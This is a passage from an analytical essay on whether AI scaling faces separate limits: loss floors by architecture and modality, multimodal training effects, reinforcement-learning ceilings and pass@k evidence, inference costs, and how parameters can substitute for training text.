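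The flat score probably isn't the limit of what the models could learn. The questions have four options, so guessing would give 25%, with a standard error of 2.7 points on 250 questions. Scores of 19% to 20% are about two standard errors below the score expected from guessing. A model of any size would get such a score if it nearly always chose the same letter and that letter was correct a fifth of the time. In that case, the models had not begun to do the task, much as the Delphi models scored at noise level on GSM8K before they later improved.

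Marín also replaced the attention patterns of one OPT model with those of another, and MMLU accuracy collapsed, in one case from 44% to zero. But the unaltered models scored 44% and 50% in this experiment, more than twice their scores in the main one. All the MMLU results are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests the test had only 16 questions. Marín acknowledges that the collapse may only mean that the parts of the two networks are incompatible.

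### What large models have adopted

The leading companies publish little about the design of their flagship models, so outsiders can't list every change in the models of 2026. The best-documented change in large models is mixture-of-experts. The ordinary models in *SMELT* come from an in-house family of this type. At one size, raising the inactive share of the model from about 85% to 95%, with roughly the same compute per token, lowered the loss by 0.071, from 1.945 to 1.874. Looping the less sparse model lowered its loss by only 0.019.

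Researchers disagree about how mixture-of-experts changes the scaling curve. Gundlach and colleagues, relying on earlier studies, treat it as a constant twofold saving. Chen and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Krajewski and colleagues in which its advantage over dense models grows with compute. Neither result is evidence of a lower floor. The formula in *SMELT* can't show whether the floor is lower either, because it assumes that sparsity changes only the penalty for limited size and leaves the floor the same.

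Looping is still at the research stage, as far as published work shows, although the largest models in *SMELT* had 54 billion parameters. Gundlach and colleagues point out that if a design's advantage appears only at scale, small experiments won't reveal it, and a developer may have to spend a great deal before finding out that it works. A shortage of chips or power could therefore slow the search for better architectures as well as the training of larger models.

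Testing whether architectures have different loss floors would cost even more. Gundlach and colleagues' fits start at 10^16 FLOP, Chen and colleagues' largest run used about 10^21, and the largest in *SMELT* used about 2 × 10^21. None of these comparisons reaches a hundredth of GPT-4's training compute, and a difference between floors is easiest to see when little reducible loss remains. A convincing test would need matched runs of two designs, with tuning and a fitted floor for each, at scales where a single run costs many millions of dollars.

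## Whether images, audio and video raise the limit

A transformer can learn from anything a developer can turn into tokens or similar units, including patches of an image and slices of sound. People who hope such data will raise the limit usually give two reasons. The first is that high-quality text is close to running out, while video is almost endless. The second is that text leaves out much of the physics, geometry and causality of the world it describes. *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), by a team at Meta and New York University that included LeCun, gives both reasons.

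These reasons have to be tested differently. If pictures only add to the supply of data, training on them should make a model better at predicting text. If they carry information that text lacks, they should improve particular abilities even in a model already trained on plenty of text.

### Counting the bytes a child sees

*Model Distillation* (Le, 2025) sets out the arithmetic behind LeCun's best-known argument. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. If each eye sends signals along a million nerve fibres, at 10 bytes per second per fibre, the child has taken in about 10^15 bytes. A training set of 10^13 tokens, at two bytes per token, is about 2 × 10^13 bytes, so the child has taken in roughly 50 times as much data.

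A later version of the comparison, in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, is less dramatic. It puts the child's vision and all the text on the internet at about 10^14 bytes each. The new figure for vision implies about one byte per fibre per second instead of ten. The figure for text looks low, because the median estimate by Villalobos and colleagues, 510 trillion tokens, would be about 2 × 10^15 bytes. On that estimate, the child has seen about a twentieth as much data as there is text on the web.

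A more basic objection is that raw bytes overstate usable information. In *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) measured how much a picture helps a model predict its caption. They shrank web images to 32 × 32 pixels, or 3,072 bytes each. Seeing the image lowered the loss on the whole caption by about 8 nats, so they concluded that such a picture gave their best models only as much information as two or three words. They estimated that images of this size contain about 6,800 nats of unpredictable detail, so only about one part in 850 helped predict the caption. The images were tiny, though, and many captions had little to do with their pictures.

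LeCun agrees that much visual detail is noise. According to The Next Web, a system trained to predict every pixel of a video produces a blurry average, so his JEPA design ignores details it can't predict. LeCun also argues, according to Le, that a system needs redundancy to learn by prediction. That is reasonable, since a system can only learn patterns that recur, but it means the number of bytes doesn't measure how much there is to learn.

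Blind children receive no visual data, yet they learn to speak and reason. According to IBM's *Tech leaders eye world models as link to smarter AI*, LeCun cites their sense of touch. His answer supports the idea that contact with the world matters, but it means giving up a calculation based on the optic nerve.

Frank (2023) estimates that, counting language alone, language models receive between 1,000 and 100,000 times as much data as a child. Sight and touch may help children learn from so few words by showing them what the words refer to. But Frank also mentions social interaction, in which the child helps produce the language it hears. LeCun's comparison shows that children have another source of data, but it doesn't show that this source explains how well they learn.

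### A floor for each kind of data

Henighan and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on images, video, image-text pairs and computer-generated mathematics problems. In each case, loss fell towards a floor as a power of compute. For text, they used published results from GPT-3 and could not meaningfully estimate the floor.

| Data | Fitted floor (nats per token) | Compute exponent | Compute needed to halve the loss above the floor |
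|---|---|---|---|
| Images, 8 × 8 pixels | 3.13 | 0.19 | about 40 times |
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 0.16 | about 80 times |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.21 | 0.10 | about 1,000 times |
| Video | 0.95 | 0.14 | about 140 times |
| Mathematics problems | 0.14 | 0.17 | about 60 times |
| Text | not measurable | 0.048 | about 1.9 million times, for the whole loss |

These results are hard to reconcile with a single limit on how far loss can fall. Even the same photographs have a different loss floor at each resolution. As resolution rises, the floor per token falls, but the floor for a whole image grows from about 600 nats to about 6,800. The floor therefore depends on the kind of data and how it is encoded, so a model trained on several kinds of data has several floors.

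It also follows that training on photographs can't lower the true floor for text, because an ideal predictor has already learned everything that could help. If the predictor is shown a picture along with a text, the floor for that text can fall by the amount of information the two share.

The mathematics result shows that a fitted floor can be higher than the lowest possible loss. Each answer follows from its question, so a perfect solver would have a loss of zero, but the fit gave a floor of 0.14. The test problems were harder than those in training, which may explain the gap.

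The loss curves all have the same shape, so in terms of loss, each new modality only adds another set of diminishing returns. Supporters of a single ceiling could cite this as evidence, but abilities may not follow the same pattern. When Henighan and colleagues retrained their image models to classify photographs, the error rate kept falling as a power of model size, even after the models' loss on predicting images had nearly stopped falling.

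### When modalities compete and when they help

A model that learns from several modalities has to share its parameters among them. Aghajanyan, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Mixed-Modal Language Models*, studied the effect in more than 250 training runs, using models of 8 million to 30 billion parameters trained on 5 to 100 billion tokens. The data included text, code, speech, images, molecules written as strings, captioned images and transcribed speech. They first fitted the Chinchilla formula to each kind of data separately. The fitted exponents imply that halving the part of the loss caused by limited data takes about 9 times as many tokens for code, 23 times as many for text and 200 times as many for images.

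They then trained models on seven pairs of these datasets, in equal parts, and fitted

loss on the pair = average of the two separate losses − S + A/N^α + B/D^β

S is the largest possible gain from what the two kinds of data have in common. The last two terms are the penalty for sharing a network, which shrinks as the number of parameters N and the total number of tokens D grow. The modalities compete, and two separate models would do better, until this penalty falls below S and training on both kinds of data together becomes the better choice.

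For speech and text, the formula predicted that the model needing the least compute to pass this point would have about 28 billion parameters and train on 45 billion tokens. The team trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens, and it beat the separate models. The run took about 9 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, so competition between these two modalities shouldn't hold back a large developer.

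The result may not apply to other pairs, because speech and text have an unusual amount in common. The team also averaged the results for the two, so a gain in speech could hide a loss in text. *Paired Multimodal Scaling Laws* (2026) points out that the formula treats the benefit S as a constant. If S is positive, the formula therefore implies that a large enough model will reach the point where the modalities help each other.

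*Scaling Laws for Native Multimodal Models* (Shukor, Fini and colleagues, 2025) reports on 457 models trained on text and images from the start to test whether adding images changes the scaling curve. Some used early fusion, in which image patches go directly into the main network, and others used late fusion, in which a separate vision network processes the images first. Loss fell as C^-0.0492 with early fusion and C^-0.0494 with late fusion, where C is compute, close to the C^-0.048 for GPT-3, which was trained on text. Early fusion worked better in small models, but the advantage disappeared as models grew.

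So images did not noticeably change the curve's slope. But these exponents describe the total loss, including the irreducible part, and would barely change if images affected only the reducible part.

### Whether vision needs more data than language

Tong and colleagues trained single networks to predict text and to generate images by gradually removing noise. For each compute budget C, they looked for the best balance between model size and data. The optimal amount of text grew as C^0.53, close to Hoffmann's equal split, while the optimal amount of visual data grew as C^0.63. By their calculation, the visual data needed relative to text would grow 51-fold as a dense model went from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters, so no single training plan would suit both modalities.

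The problem was smaller for mixture-of-experts models, whose exponents were 0.59 for text and 0.64 for vision. By the same arithmetic, the 51-fold increase falls to about tenfold. Vision's need for data therefore depends partly on the architecture.

Whether images raise the limit also seems to depend on what the model does with them. In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained mixture-of-experts models that take in images but predict only text.

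| Study | Task | Data exponent, text | Data exponent, other modalities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henighan and colleagues | Predict each kind of data | 0.27 | 0.25 to 0.36 for images and video |
| Tong and colleagues, dense | Predict text, generate images | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | Predict text, generate images | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Wu and colleagues | Predict text, with or without images | about 0.35 | 0.31 to 0.38 for text with images |

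Only Tong's models, which have to produce images as well as read them, clearly need extra data for vision. Henighan's figures deserve little weight because they resemble Kaplan's estimate for text, which later work corrected. Wu and colleagues found no consistent difference, so developers who only want a model to understand images may not need to increase visual data faster than text.

### Whether pictures improve performance on text

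Tong and colleagues compared a model trained on 520 billion text tokens with models that also received 520 billion tokens of other data. Adding raw video made predictions of ordinary web text slightly better, while adding captioned images made them worse. On a less familiar collection of text, every mixture did worse than text alone.

At 10^21 FLOP, the dense multimodal model had a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for the text-only model. (Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better.) With mixture-of-experts, the multimodal model had 12.3 and the text-only model 12.0. Both differences are about 0.02 nats of loss, in opposite directions, so there is no sign that multimodal training generally improves text prediction. Adding text to visual data did consistently improve image generation.

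Mohsin and colleagues argue that scaling multimodal models amplifies the weaknesses of each modality instead of removing them. Tong and colleagues are more optimistic. They blame competition between modalities on captions, whose language differs from other web text, and on dense networks, which can't easily divide their capacity between modalities. Their results with video support the explanation about captions, and the success of mixture-of-experts models supports the one about dense networks.

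Results from Wu and colleagues suggest that multimodal data can replace some text, though the words in its captions and articles could explain the effect. They kept the text at 250 billion tokens and added up to 75 billion tokens of images with accompanying text. Average scores on 16 text tests hardly changed. According to their fit, a mixture with 30% extra multimodal data needed 16.9% more total compute to reach the same text loss as training on text alone. About 27 units of compute used on multimodal data therefore replaced 10 of every 100 units used on text.

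Three months later, members of the same team isolated the effect of the images in *More Than Seeing* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026). They trained pairs of models at six sizes, with up to 3 billion parameters active per token. Both models in a pair received the same text in the same order, but one also received the images, while the other received blank padding in their place.

On text without images, the two losses never differed by more than 0.13%. The fitted loss floors were 1.829 with images and 1.831 without, and the exponents were identical. Average scores on 15 general language tests were also nearly the same. The images had no measurable effect on text prediction, so the benefit in the earlier study probably came from the text around the images.

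The models learned to use the images that came with text. Replacing these images with padding raised the loss on that text by 3.4% at the smallest compute budget and 8.1% at the largest.

Training on images also improved spatial reasoning on questions asked entirely in text. Across 15 tests, the largest model averaged 44.3% with images in training and 39.9% without. In Blocksworld, where a model must plan how to stack blocks in a required order, the scores were 27.6% and 21.0%. This is the best direct evidence that a model learns something from images that it doesn't readily learn from text.

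The gain is modest, however, and did not grow steadily with size. It was 3.6 points at 128 million active parameters, about 1.2 points at 590 million and 874 million, and 4.4 points at 3 billion. With one pair of runs at each size, some of this variation may be chance. The models also learned a good deal about space from text alone. Without images, the average rose from 15.1% in the smallest model to 39.9% in the largest, an increase more than five times the largest gain from images. Images may therefore be a more efficient way to learn about space rather than the only way.

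### A separate bottleneck or more data

Adding images didn't relieve a shortage of text in the experiment that isolated their effect, which suggests that modality isn't simply part of the data problem. This matters for Epoch AI's 2024 forecast, which counted images, audio and video as extra tokens for training runs in 2030. Developers could use those tokens, but a run enlarged with them might predict text little better than a smaller one.

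The models in the experiment saw most of their text only once, so it did not test a real shortage of text. Images might be more useful to a model trained many times on the same text, for example by reducing overfitting. *Scaling Laws for Multimodal Data Mixtures* (2026) proposes a formula that includes both repetition and the effect of each modality on the others, which could help determine whether they are.

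For abilities that depend on seeing, the type of data is a separate bottleneck. Tong and colleagues found that captioned images were essential for answering questions about pictures, and that more text would not have replaced them. But a small amount of specialised data provided much of the benefit. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of visual questions and 80 billion tokens of video, captioned images or plain text did better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of visual questions. In another test, models that had to predict what a robot would see after moving came close to their best performance when only 1% of their training data came from robot navigation.

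LeCun's larger claim, that human-level intelligence requires learning from the physical world, remains largely untested. The largest model in *More Than Seeing* learned from still images and used about 6 × 10^21 FLOP, less than a three-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. Tong's models learned from video, but most received it through SigLIP 2, a vision network already trained on images paired with text. Their results therefore don't show what a model could learn about the world from video alone.

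## Whether reinforcement learning and longer reasoning have ceilings of their own

The floor on loss and the shortage of text limit what a model can learn by prediction. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead trains a model to get answers right, so it could in principle keep improving a model after gains from pretraining have slowed. How far RL can improve a model depends partly on how much it relies on what the model learned in pretraining.

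### How a model learns from checked answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, describe the usual scoring rule. An attempt earns a reward of 1 if its final answer matches the known solution or its code passes the tests, and 0 otherwise.

In a common version, training then compares each reward with the average for several attempts at the same problem. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, the average is 0.25, so the correct attempts are 0.75 above it and the wrong ones 0.25 below. These differences determine how strongly training favours or discourages each attempt. If all 16 attempts fail, or all succeed, the differences are zero and the model has nothing to learn from them. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, only about 1.6% of groups of 16 attempts will contain a success to learn from.

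Feedback is also much scarcer in RL than in pretraining, where the model learns something from every token. An RL attempt thousands of tokens long ends in a single yes or no. At a success rate of 50%, that result carries one bit of information, but at 1% it carries only 0.08 bits on average. Ord estimates in *How Well Does RL Scale?* that RL gets less than a ten-thousandth as much information from each unit of compute as pretraining does.

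This helps explain why RL tends to progress slowly when a model rarely succeeds, quickly when it succeeds about half the time, and slowly again when it almost always succeeds. The way researchers measure progress also matters, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.

### The S-shaped curve and its upper limit

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to measure how performance grows with RL compute. Most of their runs trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 others from the same collection. They fitted the results with

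R = R0 + (A − R0)/(1 + (M/C)^B)

where R is the share of attempts that are correct, R0 is the share at the start and C is RL compute. A is the upper limit, M is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B determines how steep the curve is. When C is much larger than M, the formula is close to A minus a constant divided by C^B. That is the same shape as a pretraining scaling law, with a ceiling on the score in place of a floor on the loss.

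In the longest run, which took 100,000 GPU-hours, B was about 1.7 and A was 0.645. At that value of B, going from 10% to 90% of the total gain takes about 13 times as much compute. Near the limit, the remaining gap halves each time compute grows by 50%, whereas halving the reducible loss in the Chinchilla formula takes 90 times the compute. The two formulas measure different things, but their curves clearly differ in shape, with the gains from RL arriving quickly and then nearly stopping.

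The team fitted this S-curve to the first 50,000 hours, and it closely predicted the rest of the run. But the choice of formula made a large difference. A power law fitted to the same period predicted that the model would eventually get every answer right, and a power law fitted without the first 5,000 hours predicted a limit of 0.74. The team also considered only S-curves with limits between 0.45 and 0.80, which made a close prediction easier. The run itself levelled off near 0.65, which is better evidence of a limit than the fitted curve.

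Khatri and colleagues also varied the training recipe to find out what determines the limit.

| Change | Effect on the limit | Effect on speed |
|---|---|---|
| Newer formulas for turning rewards into updates (CISPO, GSPO) | Much higher | CISPO also faster in the final recipe |
| More precise arithmetic in the last layer | From 0.52 to 0.61 | Not the main effect |
| Room for 32,000 tokens per attempt instead of 14,000 | Higher | Slower at first |
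| Larger batches | Higher | Slower at first |
| A larger model | Much higher | Faster |
| Generating attempts continuously while training | About the same | Much faster |
| Different ways of rescaling rewards | About the same | About the same |

The team then combined the best choices into one recipe and reversed them one at a time. Most of these runs reached about the same limit and differed mainly in how quickly they got there. The more precise arithmetic had added nine points in a weaker recipe, but it made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model in the combined recipe. So the lower limits of the weaker recipes came largely from faults in training. Jared Kaplan said he would suspect such faults first if scaling seemed to fail.

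Even the best recipe's limit applies only to a fixed model and fixed training data, with extra compute spent on repeating the same problems. A larger mixture-of-experts model surpassed the smaller model's performance using a sixth as much RL compute. Khatri and colleagues left the effect of more training data to future work, so the 0.645 figure may partly reflect a shortage of problems.

### Whether RL creates abilities or draws them out

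It would make sense for the limit to rise with the size of the model if RL only draws out what the pretrained model can already do. Yue and colleagues tested this idea by giving models many tries at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is correct. An invented test with two problems shows how RL can raise pass@1 and lower pass@k:

| | Success per try, problem 1 | Success per try, problem 2 | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
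|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 30% | 1% | 15.5% | 96% |
| After RL | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

They found this pattern in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. The RL models did better on a single try, but the base models they were trained from overtook them within tens or hundreds of tries. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model solved about 9% more of the problems within 128 tries than its RL version did. On a harder mathematics contest, the base model could solve nearly all the problems that the RL model could.

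Lucky guesses can inflate pass@k in mathematics, but the same pattern appeared in programming, where a guess will almost never pass every test. The team also read the reasoning behind correct answers to 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems the base model had solved, and found at least one valid solution for 24 of them.

The essay *Slowdown After 2028* discusses what this could mean for forecasts. If RL mostly draws out existing abilities, the pretrained model limits what RL can achieve, but that limit may still be far away. In tests by Yue and colleagues, the RL models' success rate on one try was more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate within 256 tries, whichever RL algorithm they used. A method that made all those occasional successes reliable would greatly improve the model without giving it any new ability.

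Yue's team left open whether much longer training would change the result. Khatri and colleagues report that ProRL, another 2025 project, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours and claimed to find strategies beyond the base model's abilities. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) used artificial families of programming problems that the starting model could not solve even with many attempts. During training, reward stayed near zero for a long time, then accuracy rose abruptly to almost 100%.

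*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) found that some problems the base model had failed 256 times became solvable during RL, while the model lost the ability to solve others in the same run. When the researchers trained only on problems with no successes in eight tries, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A falling pass@256 therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned nothing new.

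But failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability either. If it solves a problem once in 1,000 tries, there is a 77% chance that 256 tries will include no success. RL could make that rare solution common, which would look like a new ability. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) built a mathematical model in which RL only changes how often a system chooses each strategy it already has, and proved that this alone can widen or narrow the range of problems the system solves in a fixed number of tries.

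Cheng and colleagues found both outcomes. RL on mathematics usually lowered pass@1024 on mathematics tests. On BoxNet, a reasoning task at which the base model rarely succeeded, it raised pass@1024 from 34% to 51%. They also classified the strategies in 3,840 answers from the RL model, and 12.7% of those answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. Because 16 answers is a small sample, many of those strategies may have been rare in the base model rather than new.

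Standard mathematics tests do little to settle the dispute, because many open models can solve nearly every question on them within 1,024 tries. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) therefore assembled harder problems, including 41 that none of the base models it tested solved in that many tries.

*What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) supports the view that RL adds few new abilities. Yang compared 20 released RL models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters with the models they started from, on physics and mathematics. Yang divided each change in score into three parts: finishing before the token limit, being right more often once finished, and solving problems that the base model had finished and got wrong in all eight tries. After subtracting the problems that only the base model solved, the last part never added more than 2.1 percentage points. Of 144 physics problems that only an RL model had solved, about five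 held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions.

RL rarely solved problems that the model had failed in eight tries, even though eight is a low bar for calling a problem unsolved. But the models Yang tested had already learned to reason at length before RL began, often from a stronger model's answers, which may have left less for RL to discover. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) applied RL directly to a model that had only been pretrained, and both pass@1 and pass@32 rose. It suggests that RL looks like mere refinement when earlier fine-tuning has already shown the model solutions to the same questions.

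### Repeated attempts and longer reasoning

A trained model can use extra compute to make more attempts or to reason for longer. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability 1%, then 100 attempts include a correct answer 63% of the time, and 500 attempts include one 99% of the time. But pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct, even if nobody could have identified the correct one.

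One way to choose is to take the most common answer, which works if wrong answers vary, as in the earlier quiz example. But if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, more attempts only make that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

Another way is to use a checker, but even a good one can accept too many wrong answers when problems are hard. Suppose 1% of attempts are right, and the checker accepts every right answer and 1% of the wrong ones. The first answer it accepts is then right only about half the time. If only 0.1% of attempts are right, that falls to about 9%. More sampling makes it more likely that the checker accepts something, but doesn't make the accepted answer more likely to be right. Repeated attempts are therefore most useful where checks are almost free of error, as with formal proofs or programs with thorough tests.

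Longer reasoning can also bring large gains. Ord analysed OpenAI's chart for o1, its first reasoning model, and found that 100 times as much inference compute raised the score on a mathematics contest from about 20% to about 80%. He found similar slopes for several other models and tests, though some levelled off below 80%.

Yang's results show how much of RL's apparent benefit can come from using a limited number of tokens better. Yang chose problems on which RL models finished more often and scored higher than their base models when both were limited to about 4,000 tokens. At that limit, the base models averaged 44% and the RL models 68%. With 64,000 tokens, the base models reached 80%. On problems chosen the same way at 8,000 tokens, the base models used extra tokens to close most of the gap with the RL models but didn't overtake them.

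Extra reasoning can't fully replace training. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) notes that RL has enabled models to do tasks that earlier models couldn't do with any amount of inference compute. Those tasks often need many steps, so a model has to learn to use a long answer productively before a larger token budget will help.

### What each kind of scaling costs

In his October 2025 essay, Ord concluded that RL compute has to grow 10,000-fold to give the same improvement as a hundredfold increase in inference compute. In the o1 chart, 100 times as much RL compute raised the contest score only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, a rise from 20% to 80% would take about 4,300 times as much RL compute, so 10,000 is a generous rounding. A later OpenAI chart fits the rule better, with a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

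Scaling RL was cheap at first because developers had used so little of it. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an early open example, used only 3.75% as much compute for RL as for pretraining, according to Khatri and colleagues. Increasing RL tenfold from 1% of pretraining compute raises the total cost of training by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase makes training 5.5 times as expensive. xAI suggested in July 2025 that Grok 4 had reached that point. Ord thought other leading developers were close to it, and that one more tenfold increase would end cheap RL scaling. He roughly estimated that RL compute would have to increase a millionfold to match the gain from one GPT generation to the next.

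Inference compute would then be the main thing left to scale. Developers pay for training once, but they pay for inference every time someone uses the model, so reasoning that is 30 times as long makes each answer about 30 times as expensive.

Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. For example, reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, took 43 million output tokens with one OpenAI model in April 2025 and 5 million with another that December. The later model cost more per token, so the total cost fell about threefold in eight months, a rate of about fivefold a year. At 5- to 10-fold a year, a 30-fold increase in cost would disappear in a year and a half to just over two years. People who want the newest abilities would still pay the high price.

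Epoch AI also doubts the 10,000-fold figure. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axis of the o1 chart, and the slope depends on a few data points. In experiments by Khatri's team, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of a standard one, though at much smaller scales. If better recipes steepen the curve, Ord's estimate describes the methods of 2024 and 2025 rather than a permanent rate. His point about costs still holds in a weaker form, because RL can no longer grow a thousandfold without taking up most of the training budget.

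### The supply of gradable tasks

RL also needs problems of suitable difficulty. Khatri's team dropped any problem that the model solved at least 90% of the time, because the model had little left to learn from it. A model also learns nothing from problems it always fails. A fixed collection of problems therefore becomes less useful as the model improves, even if every answer in it can be checked.

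Many kinds of work have no such collection. Andrew Ho left OpenAI after eight months, partly because he thinks language models generalise poorly. According to The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data*, he argues that most work is "highly contextual and not easily encoded into a gradable environment". Even if a developer records an expert doing a job well, the recording doesn't show whether a different approach would have worked. Ho expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion collecting data for particular skills. He is starting to sell such data himself, so he has a stake in the forecast.

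Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, expects models to become more specialised for the same reason. According to The Decoder, he thinks models keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics because these provide clear rewards, while their writing and simple logic have stagnated or got worse. He is only about 40% confident in this.

Cheng and colleagues found that a model's improvement in the subject it was trained on did not reliably predict how its performance would change on other tasks. They trained two models, from the Qwen and Gemma families, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the Qwen model's training improved its programming but did not produce gains on every task.

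But some gains do spread to subjects that RL barely trains on. Nearly all the recipes Yang tested that disclose their RL training mixture contained at most about 1% physics. In all sixteen recipes where the base model already had enough tokens to finish, the RL model's finished answers to physics problems were right more often than the base model's, by about three points on average. Physics problems resemble mathematics and have definite answers, though, so this is weak evidence about the kinds of work Ho has in mind.

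Developers can also extend RL to new subjects one at a time. When Khatri and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and programming together, its performance on both improved along predictable curves. Epoch AI thinks much of the effort since OpenAI's first reasoning models has gone into applying RL to more subjects. This is expensive, but it differs from buying chips or finding more text, so the supply of gradable tasks is a separate bottleneck. It would become a ceiling only for skills that nobody can find a reliable way to grade.

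### What RL still needs from pretraining

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, used chess to study both stages under controlled conditions. They pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on examples of reasoning about moves, then applied RL to chess puzzles with known solutions. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of RL. Models pretrained on more games also improved faster during RL. The team found the same pattern in a 1-billion-parameter language model pretrained on up to 200 billion tokens of mathematical text.

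RL strengthened the moves each model already preferred, and on hard puzzles it also brought out correct moves that had been almost absent before, though it reinforced some wrong ones too. Pass@16 stayed nearly flat for the larger models, and more pretraining often raised it further than RL with the same compute.

A language model has far more possible outputs than a chess player has moves, so it is even less likely to find a good answer without a strong start. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) found that RL extended what a model could do, raising pass@128 by up to 42%, but only if the tasks were slightly beyond those covered in pretraining. The gains disappeared when the tasks were already covered or too far beyond what was covered.

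RL has therefore bypassed the floor on loss, because a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at predicting text. But RL still depends on pretraining. A model has to succeed occasionally before it can learn from rewards, and pretraining largely determines which tasks it first succeeds at. If pretraining stopped improving, developers could still use RL to make rare successes reliable and then move on to slightly harder tasks. Nobody has shown how far this process can continue in a large language model before the next task is out of reach.

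## Whether more of one input can make up for too little of another

A developer short of one input usually tries to use more of another. Laboratories repeat text when they lack new text, and train for longer when they lack chips. Whether scaling has one limit or several depends largely on how well these substitutions work. If inputs can replace one another, a shortage of any of them only makes progress more expensive, and the shortages act as a single limit by raising the total cost. If they can't, the scarcest input holds up progress however plentiful the others are, and each input is a separate limit.

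### How far size can replace text

Under the Chinchilla formula, more parameters can make up for some lack of training text, and vice versa. The table shows how large a model would have to be to match Chinchilla's predicted loss with less text.

| Share of Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens | Parameters needed for the same loss | Training compute, relative to Chinchilla's |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70 billion | 1 |
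| Half | about 345 billion | 2.5 times |
| A third | about 2.5 trillion | 12 times |
| A quarter | about 150 trillion | 550 times |
| Less than 23% | no number is enough | |

A model trained on less text than Chinchilla needs more parameters to match it. The increase is modest at first, then very large, and below about 320 billion tokens no number of parameters is enough. Gopher was trained on only 300 billion tokens, so by the formula even an infinitely large Gopher would have a loss of 1.941, slightly worse than Chinchilla's 1.937. Likewise, a model with fewer than about 2.9 billion parameters could not match Chinchilla with any amount of text.

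More text changes these limits. With unlimited parameters, the lowest reachable loss is about 1.85 on Chinchilla's training text and about 1.73 on the usable public stock of text, though the second figure lies far outside the fitted range. In the refit by Besiroglu and colleagues, the loss floor is 1.82, so no model could reach 1.73 on their constants.

For a developer who has to reuse text, a larger model probably makes up for even less missing text than the table suggests. Lovelace and colleagues point out that the formula assumes the model sees every token only once. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes how Muennighoff and colleagues changed it for repeated text. In their version, parameters beyond the number that suits the corpus add less and less, and their total benefit has an upper limit.

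### Whether two shortages add up

The Chinchilla formula adds the penalty for limited model size to the penalty for limited training text. Under this formula, a shortage of text raises the loss by the same number of nats in a small model as in a large one. Several experiments from 2026 contradict this.

Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 72 million to 1.4 billion parameters on 100 to 400 million distinct tokens, and tuned the settings and the number of passes over the data for each combination. Larger models showed a bigger gap in loss between the smaller and larger corpora. This makes sense because a small model can't learn most of what the extra text offers. When the team used results from the smaller corpora to predict the losses on 400 million tokens, the typical error was 0.031 nats with the Chinchilla formula and 0.006 with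 a formula in which model size and the amount of text interact.

Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, found the same kind of interaction in larger runs. They used 404 training runs from an earlier project and 134 of their own, with models of up to 6.4 billion parameters, and fitted

loss = floor + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

If k is 1, this is the Chinchilla formula. On the two sets of runs, k came out between 0.31 and 0.45.

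k is easiest to understand by looking at how much each shortage would raise the loss on its own. Suppose that too little text would add 0.20 nats to the loss of a model with unlimited parameters, and too few parameters would add 0.10 nats to the loss of a model trained on unlimited text.

| Rule | Loss above the floor with both shortages | Gain from unlimited parameters | Gain from unlimited text |
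|---|---|---|---|
| Sum (k = 1) | 0.300 | 0.100 | 0.200 |
| k = 0.85 | 0.273 | 0.073 | 0.173 |
| k = 0.4 | 0.213 | 0.013 | 0.113 |
| Larger of the two (k close to 0) | 0.200 | 0 | 0.100 |

As k falls, the smaller shortage matters less. At 0.4, completely removing the shortage of parameters would gain only 0.013 nats. Extra parameters also become a poorer replacement for text. Under the sum, unlimited parameters could offset a rise of up to 50% in the text penalty, but with k at 0.4 they could offset only about 7%.

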